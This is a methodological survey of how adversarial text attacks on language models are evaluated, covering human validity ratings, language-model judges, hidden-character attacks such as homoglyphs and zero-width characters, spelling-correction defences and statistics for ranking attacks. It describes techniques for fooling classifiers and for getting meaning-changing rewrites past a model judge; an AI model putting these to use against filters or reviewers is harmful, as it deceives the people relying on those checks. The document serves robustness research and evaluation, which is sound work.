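PWWS scored almost as well as TextFooler on isolated words but much worse in context, as one would expect if many of its synonyms have the wrong sense.

To estimate how many whole texts were valid, Hauser and colleagues required every swap in a text to be acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable swaps and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, then

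share of valid attacks ≈ p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

With TextFooler's q of 0.24, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two swaps 5.8%, and a text with three 1.4%. The estimated share of valid texts overall was around 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. These estimates are the basis for the claim that 96% to 99% of these attacks do not preserve meaning.

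The formula assumes that the quality of one swap is independent of the others in the same text. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but argue that their estimates are still likely to be too high, partly because readers become less forgiving as changes accumulate. The estimates could also be too low. If the swaps in each text were either all good or all bad, and every text had the same number of swaps, the figure for TextFooler would be 24% instead of 4%. The low ratings for individual swaps are therefore stronger evidence than the estimates for whole texts.

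### When people write the attacks

These failures might occur because the algorithms are poor or because valid word swaps that fool a model are hard to find. Mozes and colleagues tested this by asking 43 people to attack a film-review classifier. The participants could replace words but not add or delete any. After each change they saw the model's new prediction, and the interface highlighted the words that most influenced the prediction.

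Participants fooled the model on 86% of reviews when they could make any swaps they liked, but on only 48.8% when they also had to preserve meaning and grammar. Other readers then rated the sentiment of the edited reviews. The table compares the participants' results with those of four automated attacks on the same 170 reviews. The query counts are averages over the successful examples that kept the original sentiment.

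| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

The human participants were less successful than TextFooler and worse at keeping the sentiment, although they had been told to preserve it. Readers did not find their texts significantly more or less natural than those of the automated attacks. The participants' clear advantage was that they used fewer queries, but the count of 10.9 excludes the queries needed to highlight the important words. Including those would bring the total for a 200-word review to about 211.

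The experiment suggests that preserving meaning makes the task harder for any attacker, but it does not show that valid examples are rare. Participants could not try thousands of combinations, and they had to edit one word at a time when rephrasing a whole clause might have been easier.

BAE kept the sentiment in 82% of these reviews but only 55.4% of the texts in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. These reviews were not limited to 50 words, so they usually had more unchanged text showing the sentiment. Mozes and colleagues also averaged several readers' ratings, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes, and excluded 80 texts whose average rating was exactly at the midpoint.

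### Why TextBugger's 94.9% is not comparable

TextBugger's user study looks much more favourable than any of these. Li and colleagues collected 3,177 answers from 297 people about 500 original and 500 adversarial texts, taken from film reviews and online comments. The readers correctly labelled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the adversarial texts.

This is good evidence that TextBugger rarely changed the label of those texts, but little evidence that their exact meaning survived, because the readers saw each text alone and judged only whether it was positive or negative, or toxic or not. The table shows how much the questions and materials differed between studies, and includes a small check by Zhu and colleagues, who asked five volunteers whether 100 altered instructions for language models still meant the same thing.

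| Study | What readers judged | What they saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Label | One review or comment | 94.9% correct for TextBugger |
| Mozes and colleagues | Sentiment | One film review | 93% kept for TextFooler |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Label | One text of up to 50 words | 85.9% correct for TextFooler |
| Zhu and colleagues | Same meaning or not | An original and an altered instruction | At least 85% acceptable |
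| Morris and colleagues | Whether the changes preserve meaning | Two texts with the differences highlighted | Average of 3.28 out of 5 for TextFooler |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether each swap preserves meaning | A short passage with the swap highlighted | About 4% of TextFooler's texts valid, by calculation |

TextFooler's results alone range from 93% to about 4%. Both figures can be right, because a review can keep its overall sentiment while several of its words change meaning. The gap between TextBugger's 94.9% and TextFooler's 4% therefore mostly reflects a difference in the questions readers were asked. A fair comparison of the attacks would need the same kind of readers to answer the same questions about both attacks' versions of the same texts.

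Two reported figures for the share of changes that readers notice are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues report that readers found 30.1% of TextBugger's changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers found 45.28% of the altered words, but this covers only the texts those readers had already flagged as altered, which were 60.33% of the total. If flagged and unflagged texts had equal numbers of altered words, readers found about 27% of all altered words, which is closer to the TextBugger result.

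### What strict rules throw away

TFAdjusted's thresholds may reject many valid examples, so its low success rates don't necessarily show that models are hard to fool with valid texts. Morris and colleagues set the thresholds where the average rating reached "agree", but some swaps that fall below them are still good. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted swaps with word similarities below 0.9 and sentence similarities below 0.98.

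Hauser and colleagues therefore tried milder rules. They first changed only TextFooler's similarity test, so that it compared each new version of a text with the original instead of the previous version. With essentially the same thresholds, this cut the attack's success rate against BERT from 85.0% to 25.0% on news items and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews. With minimum similarities of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, the rates were 7.5% and 11.1%. BERT's apparent robustness thus depends heavily on where the researcher sets the limit, which can't be seen from results at a single strict setting.

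Another objection is that some attackers do not need good grammar or an innocent appearance. Someone posting abuse needs readers to recognise the insult, but a misspelling or a clumsy word may not matter. A phishing email must also look ordinary, or its target may become suspicious. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which system an attack targets and to justify their criteria for that system. For the abusive comment, the important question is whether readers would still label it abusive, and TFAdjusted's rules would greatly understate the danger.

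### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers now ask a language model whether a change preserves meaning. An early example is *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), which used GPT-4 alongside human raters to evaluate word-level attacks.

In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) rewrite a user's question so that a language model gives an answer its supplied document does not support. They count an attack as successful only if a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judges that the original and rewritten questions imply each other. The test has to run in both directions because one sentence can imply another without being equivalent to it. For example, "the performance was perfect" implies "the performance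 was good", but the reverse is false.

Sharma and colleagues compared the judge with two people on 150 examples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge's kappa was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.68 would mean that the judge and the person agreed on 84% of examples and still disagreed on 16%.

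Even with this check on meaning, some attacks often succeeded. In a test where the supplied documents contradicted common knowledge, an attack that rewrites whole questions succeeded on 70.3% of the questions that GPT-5 mini had originally answered faithfully. On five smaller open models, the highest success rates were 27.3% and 10.7% for two attacks that replace individual words, and 60.7% for a rewriting attack. TFAdjusted's low success rates may therefore partly reflect the limits of replacing individual words, though attacking these models on these tasks is very different from attacking a BERT classifier.

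A judge that is reliable on ordinary text may be less reliable on the output of an attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with human labels and found that the judges' accuracy fell to near chance under the conditions that attacks create. Those judges had to recognise harmful answers, not changes in meaning, so the result is only a general warning.

An attack is more likely to get a rewrite that changes the meaning past a language model judge if it can query the judge during its search. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 10% of such rewrites, and its errors are independent. An attack that tries 20 of them has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one accepted. Measuring how often the judge agrees with people on ordinary paraphrases would not reveal this. Researchers who use a language model as a judge should therefore have people check a random sample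 of each attack's final successful examples, because one attack may exploit the judge's mistakes more than another.

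## Comparing visible misspellings with changes that readers cannot see

The readers in these studies judged visible changes. An attack can also change the stored characters without changing how the text looks on screen, which leaves readers nothing to judge. The usual limits on edits or changed words do not make these hidden changes comparable to typos and synonyms.

### Three meanings of "invisible"

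Researchers call a change invisible or imperceptible in at least three senses:

- The changed text looks identical to the original on a screen, even side by side.
- A reader who has not seen the original notices nothing odd.
- Software that checks the text raises no alarm.

The table applies these senses to six ways of changing the word "perfect".

| Change | Does it look identical? | Would a reader without the original notice? | Can simple software catch it? |
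|---|---|---|---|
| Typo, such as "perfcet" | No | Often, though it may pass as an honest slip | Yes, with a spell checker |
| Synonym, such as "spotless" | No | Only if the word fits badly | Not with a spell checker |
| Homoglyph (a look-alike letter) | Yes or nearly, depending on the font | Rarely | Yes, by looking for mixed alphabets |
| Zero-width character | Yes, in common fonts | No | Yes, with a list of such characters |
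| Reordering characters | Yes, if the program follows the usual display rules | No | Yes, with a list |
| Deletion characters | Yes, if the program carries out the deletion | No | Yes, with a list |

Hidden characters are among the easiest changes for software to find, although people have the most trouble noticing them. A writer can easily type "perfcet" by accident but would hardly ever put a Cyrillic letter inside an English word. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) similarly separates "human-like" attacks, such as misspelling, from "non-human-like" ones, such as homoglyphs.

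Readers do not always take typos for honest mistakes. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, asked online workers to rate film-review sentences from 1 (certainly written by a human and unaltered) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer). The average rating was 2.05 for original sentences, 2.24 for sentences altered by TextFooler, 2.55 for those altered by a typo attack and 2.68 for those altered by BAE. The typo attack could misspell up to half of the words, so sentences with a single typo might have scored lower.

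Some papers use "imperceptible" more loosely. *RTD-Guard* applies it to word swaps, which anyone comparing the original and altered texts would see at once. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) calls this looser sense "semantic" imperceptibility, as opposed to visual imperceptibility.

### How the screen and the model come to read different texts

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbered characters. To display it, a program looks up each character's picture in a font and follows special characters that control the layout. A language model works directly from the stored characters, so a human reader and a model can receive different text from the same file.

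Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, divide the attacks that exploit this gap into four classes:

- **Homoglyphs.** The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same in most fonts but have different numbers. A word with the wrong one may be rare or unknown to the model.
- **Invisible characters.** Some characters take up no space on the screen. The model may treat one as an unknown symbol, or may split the word that contains it.
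- **Reorderings.** Control characters let a program mix English with languages written from right to left, such as Arabic. They can also make the display order differ from the stored order. In one example, a reader saw "account 1234", but the translation system read and translated "4321".
- **Deletions.** A stored backspace can remove the letter before it from the display, while the model still reads both the letter and the backspace.

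These effects depend on the software. A font may draw a character that is meant to be invisible, and programs differ in how they handle some control characters. Deletions are harder to use because most systems leave out the deleted characters when someone copies and pastes the text.

Homoglyphs vary in how alike they look. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which used the same four classes to test GPT models on computer code, distinguishes two official lists. One contains characters that fonts are supposed to draw identically, and the other contains characters that people often confuse. An attack that uses the second list is not strictly invisible.

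### What hidden characters did to models

Boucher and colleagues tested the four classes on eight models, including commercial services from Google and Microsoft. They measured the budget in injections, from zero to five per text. An injection was one invisible character, one homoglyph, one reordering, or one letter followed by a backspace that deletes it.

They placed the injections using differential evolution, a search that keeps a group of candidates and combines them over several rounds. With 32 candidates and up to ten rounds, this search needs at most about 350 queries per text.

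The table gives the strongest results on three open models with up to five injections. In these tests, the attacker tried to obtain each possible label in turn.

| Task | Model | Highest success rate | Effect of invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | RoBERTa | 80.0% | Effective |
| Finding names in a text | BERT | 90.2% | None |
| Recognising one of six emotions | DistilBERT | 79.2% | None |

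These figures overstate what the edits achieved. The first task has three labels, and the targets include the label that the model already gives the unchanged text, so an attacker who changes nothing succeeds on a third of the targets. If the attack kept those successes, it succeeded on 70% of the targets that required a change, because (80.0 − 33.3) / 66.7 = 0.70. The same correction lowers the emotion result from 79.2% to 75%. The name-finding test was also lenient, because it counted an attack as successful if any part of the output had the target label.

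Invisible characters also had no effect on IBM's toxic-comment classifier, though the other three classes lowered its performance by up to 75%. Boucher and colleagues think the unaffected models' tokenisers probably discard these characters.

They also compared their attacks with TextAttack's versions of TextBugger, DeepWordBug, PWWS and two genetic attacks. With a budget of ten injections, the hidden edits fooled RoBERTa about as often as the visible ones. Hidden edits can therefore be a serious threat, but the result can't be used to rank the methods, because the visible attacks kept their own limits on changes and used different searches, and the comparison did not match the number of queries.

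TextAttack now includes a recipe for *Bad Characters* with all four classes. By default, the recipe allows one homoglyph, aims for a particular label, and attacks even texts that already have that label. Recipes such as TextFooler's accept any wrong label, so running the two at their defaults would compare different goals as well as different edits.

### Text that looks strange but stays readable

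Readers notice some character changes but can still read the text with little trouble. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) tested such changes with VIPER, a program that gives each character a fixed probability p of being replaced by a similar-looking one. Unlike the other attacks, VIPER does not query the model or search for the most damaging edit.

It can draw its replacements from three sources:

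- The "easy" set adds one fixed accent or similar mark to each letter, as in "Ĉôffêê".
- The description-based set uses characters whose official names refer to the same letter.
- The image-based set turns each character into a picture of 24 × 24 pixels and picks characters with similar pictures.

Six people tried to type out the original sentences. Even when VIPER replaced 80% of the characters, people recovered at least 93% of the characters on average with every set. They reproduced 75% of the sentences exactly with the easy set, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered sentences. The small difference probably came from copying mistakes, such as using the wrong quotation marks.

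The models did much worse. With 40% of the characters replaced, three programs that label parts of speech all fell below 60% of their normal performance. Toxic-comment classifiers were more robust, losing about 30% of their performance only when VIPER replaced 90% of the characters. Eger and colleagues also report that 10% replacement lowered the toxicity score of 24.1% of toxic comments. A lower score need not change the label, so this figure is not an attack success rate in the usual sense.

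The easy and description-based sets reduced the models' performance almost equally, although people found the easy set much easier to read. Human reading difficulty is therefore a poor guide to how much a change harms a model's performance.

### Why a common budget fails

The table gives the sizes of several changes to one word in the lower-case sentence "perfect performance by the actor". The sizes for deletions and reorderings follow the method of Boucher and colleagues, who inserted two characters for each deletion and ten for each reordering.

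| Change | Edit distance | Words changed | Visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One zero-width character | 1 | 1 of 5 | No |
| One exact homoglyph | 1 | 1 of 5 | No |
| One hidden deletion | 2 | 1 of 5 | No |
| One reordering | At least 10 | 1 of 5 | No |
| "perfct" | 1 | 1 of 5 | Yes |
| "perfcet" | 2 | 1 of 5 | Yes |
| "spotless" | 6 | 1 of 5 | Yes |

A limit of one edit allows both the zero-width character and "perfct", though readers can see only the misspelling. It rejects an invisible reordering because that takes several edits. DeepWordBug's limit of 30 edits would allow 30 zero-width characters but at most three reorderings.

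The modification rate doesn't distinguish these changes either, because each change in the table affects one word. A sentence encoder is itself a language model that processes stored characters, so its similarity score may be low for a text that looks identical to the original. A similarity threshold could then reject the least visible changes while accepting an ill-fitting synonym.

Counting injections works when an experiment compares only hidden edits, but the count has no natural limit. Boucher and colleagues point out that an attacker can add more injections without any visible effect, and they put 1,000 invisible characters in the title of their own paper. A very large number could still distort an experiment by pushing the end of a text past the victim model's length limit.

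### Measuring the distance between pictures

One possible remedy is to compare what appears on the screen. Boucher and colleagues suggest a limit on the difference in pixels between the displayed texts as an alternative to human judgement. If R(x) is a picture of text x in a fixed font and size, a simple version adds up the differences over all pixels p:

D(x, x′) = Σₚ |R(x)ₚ − R(x′)ₚ|

A zero-width character or an exact homoglyph gives a distance of 0, while a typo gives a positive distance. Unlike edit distance, this measure therefore separates hidden changes from visible ones.

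Pixel distance is much less useful for comparing two visible changes. Swapping two letters alters a small part of the image, but deleting one moves every later letter on the line. "Perfct performance by the actor" could be far from the original in pixels, even though a reader sees one small typo. A program could align the letters first, but the measure would still not account for meaning, so changing a rating from "1/10" to "7/10" would count as a small change because it alters very few pixels.

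The experiment by Eger and colleagues is another reason for caution. Their image-based set replaced characters with ones that have similar pictures, but people made more mistakes with it than with the description-based set. For example, it could replace "h" with "b", which looks similar but is a different letter. The image-based set also altered numbers and punctuation, which are harder to recover, so the two sets are not perfectly comparable.

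The picture distance works best as a yes-or-no test of whether two texts look identical. The test has to cover the fonts and programs that readers use. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam detection, checked its hidden changes on phones. The homoglyphs and invisible characters looked the same on Android and iOS after transmission. The study limited its invisible attacks to those two classes and treated visible attacks separately.

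### How spelling correction changes the ranking

A filter can change how attacks rank because it removes only some edits. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, measured this for typos. Their attacker could change one inner letter of one word in a short film review, excluding stopwords and words of fewer than four letters. It tried every allowed edit until one flipped the label. In a small check, readers found that 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews kept their original sentiment.

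Pruthi and colleagues placed two correctors in front of BERT. One was After the Deadline, an existing spell checker. The other was a neural network they had trained to guess the intended word. When it could not, it inserted the neutral word "a". The table gives BERT's accuracy after the attacks.

| Allowed edit | No corrector | After the Deadline | Trained corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
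| Swap two letters | 64.1% | 84.5% | 88.3% |
| Delete a letter | 59.2% | 73.0% | 81.1% |
| Use a neighbouring key | 54.3% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| Insert a letter | 46.2% | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| Any of the four | 45.8% | 67.0% | 75.0% |

Inserting a letter did the most damage when the victim model had no corrector, but deleting a letter did the most when it used the After the Deadline corrector. With the trained corrector, the four typos ranked in the same order as with no corrector. The ranking of even these simple typos therefore depends on which corrector the victim uses.

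The effect on a comparison with synonyms could be larger. The last row converts to success rates of 49% without a corrector, 25% with After the Deadline and 15% with the trained corrector. If a synonym attack succeeded on 30% of the same reviews and the correctors left its words alone, it would succeed less often than the typos on the unprotected model and more often on both protected ones.

Correcting spelling can also help the attacker. Under the one-letter attack, the accuracy of an LSTM that reads whole words was 58.6% without a spell checker and 55.8% when After the Deadline, a spell checker, corrected the input first. Without a spell checker, most typos turn a word into the same "unknown" symbol. The spell checker may turn different typos into different wrong words, which gives the attacker more inputs to choose from.

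Pruthi and colleagues call this property sensitivity and measure it as the share of possible misspellings that reach the classifier as distinct inputs. For models such as BERT, sensitivity was 11.3% with the neutral-word corrector and 30.3% with a version that passed unrecognised words through unchanged. The most accurate corrector is not always the best defence. A third version got fewer words wrong than either of these (6.9%, compared with 10.6% for the neutral-word version), but it protected BERT slightly less well than the neutral-word version, with 73.0% accuracy under attack.

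### How cleaning up characters changes the ranking

Hidden edits require a different filter. A program can remove invisible characters, apply stored deletions and put reordered letters into the order shown on screen. It can also replace each homoglyph with the ordinary letter, but it would need a very large table of look-alikes.

Eger and colleagues tested a simple filter that replaced every unusual character with the standard one that looked most like it. The filter brought performance almost back to normal on the easy set, but it worked less well on the description-based replacements, whose shapes differ more from the originals.

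Boucher and colleagues tried a more general defense on their translation model. They turned each text into a picture and used character-recognition software to read it back. This stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings and deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. It also lowered the translation score on unchanged text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread ordinary letters.

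That experiment reused adversarial texts made for the unprotected model. An attacker who could query the protected system might have found homoglyphs that the recognition software misread. The test of Pruthi's correctors was harder because the attacker searched for typos that fooled the corrector and the classifier together.

A defence against typos may need the same clean-up. One such defence stopped nearly all of Charmer's attacks when they were limited to lower-case English letters, but not when they could use other characters.

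### Whether spell checkers justify leaving out typos

*RTD-Guard*, the 2026 detection method, was tested only on word swaps. The paper leaves out character-level attacks on the grounds that they "are often easily filtered by spell-checkers", but it reports no experiment with a spell checker. It leaves out attacks that rewrite whole sentences because, it says, they have low success rates and preserve meaning poorly.

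The evidence only partly supports the claim that typos are easy to filter. The spelling corrector After the Deadline halved the success rate of one-letter typos against BERT, but those typos still lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 67.0%, and two edits lowered it to 55.0%. The better corrector still left accuracy at 68.0% after two edits. These experiments are old, and a modern language model might correct spelling better, but the claim needs a test with a named filter.

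If an effective filter were enough to disqualify an attack, synonym attacks would be disqualified too. *RTD-Guard* uses a model trained to spot replaced words. It hides the five most suspicious tokens from the victim model and flags the text if the victim's confidence in its prediction changes sharply. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary texts, it caught between 96.3% and 100% of the adversarial texts from TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TFAdjusted on three datasets.

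Those detection rates cannot be compared directly with the spelling correction results. The adversarial texts came from an existing collection made to fool BERT without a detector, so the attacks could not be adjusted to avoid *RTD-Guard*. A fairer test would let typo and synonym attacks query the same system, protected by both a spell checker and a detector of replaced words.

Leaving out typos is reasonable when evaluating a detector intended only for word swaps. But such an evaluation does not support the broader conclusion that word-level attacks are the main practical threat, because it does not test typos.

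### The dispute over whether attacks must be imperceptible

Some researchers include invisibility in the definition of an attack. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) says that adversarial examples must not be easy for people to notice, and that researchers use automatic measures because human checks are expensive. The earlier survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) accepts visible errors only when the aim is to make a model more robust. It argues that such errors would rarely fool a real system because people and grammar checkers would spot them.

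Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that much of this research does not reflect what real attackers want. They recommend testing attacks on security tasks and released Advbench, a collection of datasets for doing so. One of their examples, as Tonni and colleagues summarise it, is an offensive message that has to get past a web filter, like the abusive comment in the previous section.

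Gilmer and colleagues made a more general version of this argument in 2018. They list five degrees of freedom an attacker may have, and the table applies these to text.

| Attacker's freedom | What the text must do | Changes that could qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Look the same as a given original | Zero-width characters, exact homoglyphs |
| Content-preserving change | Keep the content of a given original | The above, readable typos, accents, good synonyms |
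| Non-suspicious input | Look like a genuine text | Any natural text, with no original needed |
| Content-constrained input | Carry a certain kind of content | Any text that carries it |
| Unconstrained input | Nothing in particular | Any text |

Which row applies depends partly on the reader's role. In the boxing-stream example, the audience is on the attacker's side. In another example, a person posts compromising pictures of someone to harass them, and the viewers are neither accomplices nor targets. The pictures must show the victim clearly but need not look unedited.

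The case against a general requirement that changes be invisible is stronger. If invisibility meant that two texts had to look identical, PWWS, TextFooler and DeepWordBug would not qualify, and only attacks with hidden characters would remain. If it meant that a reader must not become suspicious, it would matter only where a reader checks the text and can act on the suspicion, and many filters run before anyone reads the text.

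But some attacks do have to look normal. Like the phishing emails discussed earlier, the fake reviews that Tonni and colleagues mention must deceive both a filter and a person. A visible typo may be a real disadvantage in such attacks, especially since security courses teach people to look for poor writing.

Visible typos can be worth studying even where no realistic attacker would use them. The essay *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* distinguishes studying adversarial examples as a research problem from studying them as a real-world threat. An experiment on how a model handles misspelled words does not need an attacker, but researchers should not present its results as a measure of security risk.

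### Separate rankings or a shared filter

One way to compare visible and hidden changes is to rank attacks separately for each threat model. One ranking would require texts to look identical and would include only hidden characters and exact homoglyphs, with a limit on injections. Another would require that readers not become suspicious, and would judge typos and synonyms by the same human check. A third would require only that the content survive, and would allow every kind of edit.

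An attack can appear in more than one of these rankings, but evaluators may first have to separate its edits by type. TextBugger is the clearest example, because TextAttack's version mixes look-alike characters with visible misspellings and synonyms. A single success rate would not show how many successes depended on changes that readers cannot see.

The second option is a single ranking in which every attack faces the same filter. The filter would clean up unusual characters, correct spelling and perhaps look for replaced words. Each attack would query the complete system, so it could search for edits that survive the filter. The researcher would also report the system's accuracy on unchanged text and how many ordinary texts it wrongly flags, because a filter that rejects everything would stop every attack.

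A shared filter puts all the attacks on one scale, but the choice of filter strongly affects the result. Using only a spell checker puts typos at a disadvantage, and using only a detector of replaced words does the same to synonyms. A shared filter is therefore most useful for testing a particular system, because the researcher can use that system's own filter. A general comparison has no such filter to copy, so separate rankings suit it better.

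## How to turn the measurements into a ranking

A controlled experiment gives several figures for each attack, including its success rate, the number of queries it uses and the size of its changes. A ranking based on these figures can still be wrong, because the averages for different attacks may cover different texts and small differences may be due to chance.

### Averages that cover different texts

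Suppose two attacks, A and B, each try the same 100 texts. The figures are invented.

| | Texts beaten | Average share of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| A, all successes | 90 | 15% |
| B, all successes | 40 | 8% |
| A, on the 40 texts that both beat | 40 | 7% |
| A, on the 50 texts that only A beat | 50 | 21.4% |

A changes fewer words than B on the texts where both attacks succeed. B seems to make smaller changes overall only because A's average also includes 50 harder texts on which B failed. This is a selection effect, because each attack's average counts only the texts on which it succeeded.

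The effect can appear within a single attack as its query budget grows. When Guo and colleagues attacked BERT on IMDB reviews, TextFooler succeeded on 40.30% of texts with 400 queries and changed 3.06% of the words on average. With 1,000 queries, those figures rose to 75.00% and 5.38%. TextFooler stops at its first success, so the extra queries should not have altered the texts on which it had already succeeded. The additional successes must have changed about 8.1% of the words on average, since (75.00 × 5.38 − 40.30 × 3.06) / (75.00 − 40.30) ≈ 8.1.

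Guo and colleagues left an attack out of their quality comparison if its success rate was more than 20 points below the others. This rule excludes the largest gaps in success rate, but it still allows a comparison between TextFooler at 75.00% and their own attack at 93.28%.

A better remedy is to compare the size of changes only on texts that every attack beat, as Yoo and colleagues did, but this shared set shrinks with each attack added. A median over all attacked texts can include failures if each one is counted as needing a change above the limit. In the invented example, this median can be calculated for A but not for B, which failed on more than half of the texts.

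### How much of a gap could be chance

An attack's success rate would be slightly different on another sample of texts. For a success rate p on n randomly chosen texts, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a success rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 texts, 3.5 with 500 and 2.5 with 1,000. The count n includes only the attacked texts, not those the victim had already misclassified. The formula is unreliable for rates close to 0% or 100%.

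Running two attacks on the same texts usually allows a more precise comparison, because a text that is easy for one attack tends to be easy for the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of paired analysis for two language models that answer the same questions. For attacks, each text scores 1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B succeeds and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference between the success rates. Its standard error, using the formula in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), is

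SE = √(variance of the scores / n)

The 95% margin is again 1.96 times the standard error. The table shows two invented results for 1,000 texts.

| | A and B mostly beat the same texts | A and B often beat different texts |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 750 | 600 |
| Only A succeeds | 50 | 200 |
| Only B succeeds | 20 | 170 |
| Neither succeeds | 180 | 30 |
| Success rates of A and B | 80% and 77% | 80% and 77% |
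| Difference, with margin | 3.0 ± 1.6 points | 3.0 ± 3.8 points |

Each attack has the same success rate in both columns, but only the left column is good evidence that A is stronger. McNemar's test, a standard test for such counts, uses only the texts on which exactly one attack succeeded. If each attack were equally likely to be the one that succeeded, a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 experiments.

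These counts also show how much the attacks complement each other. Together, A and B succeed on 820 texts in the left column and 970 in the right. To measure a model's robustness, Carlini and colleagues recommend this combined count, which takes the best attack on each input. For that purpose, an attack that ranks second can still be worth running.

DeepWordBug picks letters at random, so a second run may give a different result. Yoo and colleagues classify ranked greedy search as deterministic, but the typos it chooses from can still be random. PWWS takes its candidates from a dictionary, so it needs only one run if the victim model's outputs are stable.

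Researchers can run a random attack with, say, five seeds (starting values for the random number generator) and average the five results for each text. They should not count the attack as successful on a text just because one run succeeded, since that would give it five times as many queries. An attack with a 50% chance of success on each run would then be counted as successful 97% of the time.

Five runs on the same 100 texts are not equivalent to one run on 500 texts. The same problem affects human ratings. Guo and colleagues had ten volunteers label 50 adversarial examples from each of five attacks. On short film reviews, average accuracy was 70.4% for LBA and 67.5% for LeapAttack. Each average comes from 500 answers but only 50 texts, so the 2.9-point gap could easily depend on which texts the researchers drew.

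*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions to handle a similar problem, that of having several paraphrases of each question. For attacks, a program can draw texts at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, keeping all the runs and ratings for each text together. It repeats this several thousand times and recalculates the difference between the attacks each time. The middle 95% of these differences is the interval.

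Different texts can be related too. In BODEGA, the benchmark for misinformation detectors, the 416 propaganda sentences come from at most about 75 newspaper articles. If attacks tend to succeed or fail together on sentences from the same article, the usual margin is too narrow, and the program should resample whole articles.

### One budget, a curve or several winners

The simplest ranking orders attacks by their success rate at one budget, such as 500 queries and changes to 20% of the words. This ranking is easy to read and to test for statistical significance, but another budget may reverse the order, as it did for TextBugger and TextFooler. Researchers therefore need to choose the budget before they see the results.

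If each attack's success is plotted as a curve against queries or size of change, the ranking doesn't depend on a single query count or change size. If two curves cross, neither attack is better overall, and a report can state the range in which each one has the higher success.

Curves can also reveal mistakes. Carlini and colleagues point out that success should never fall as the allowed change grows, and that an image attack without any limit should reach 100%. The second check doesn't always apply to text. PWWS cannot replace a word that has no synonyms, so its curve may level off below 100% even if the software works correctly.

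Some attacks look for a small change, while others use up a fixed budget. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019), a study of image attacks, runs the fixed-budget attacks several times with different budgets and records the smallest successful change for each image. The same method would suit the published version of DeepWordBug, which keeps editing until it reaches its limit. The query count would then have to include all the runs.

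Another option is to keep every attack that no other attack dominates. One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The table applies this rule to results from *PivotAttack* for one victim model, with 100 queries per text. Each cell gives the success rate and the share of words changed.

| Attack | Yelp | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| PivotAttack | 16.8%, 1.4% | 50.6%, 5.1% |
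| LimeAttack | 11.9%, 2.5% | 48.3%, 5.0% |
| TextHacker | 14.5%, 5.9% | 44.9%, 5.9% |

PivotAttack dominates both of the others on Yelp. On the film reviews, LimeAttack also stays in the winning set, but only because its share of changed words was 0.1 points lower. That gap could be due to chance or the selection effect, so the comparison should use changes on shared texts and ignore gaps smaller than their margins. Using many measures also weakens the method, because almost every attack will be best on at least one of them.

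### The BODEGA score and what it leaves out

A combined score always gives a single order. Przybyła and colleagues designed the BODEGA score so that they would not have to choose a minimum similarity. For an original text x and a changed text x′, it is

BODEGA(x, x′) = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

- Confusion is 1 if the victim's decision changed and 0 if it did not.
- Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. For longer texts, BODEGA pairs up similar sentences and averages their ratings.
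- Character similarity is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text.

An attack's overall score is the average over all the texts it was run on. Failures count as 0, so the overall score avoids the selection effect. The published similarity parts are still affected because they are averages over successes only.

The character part favours typos over synonyms. In "perfect performance by the actor", changing "perfect" to "perfcet" gives a character similarity of 0.94, while changing it to "spotless" gives 0.82. The synonym would need a higher BLEURT rating to make up the difference.

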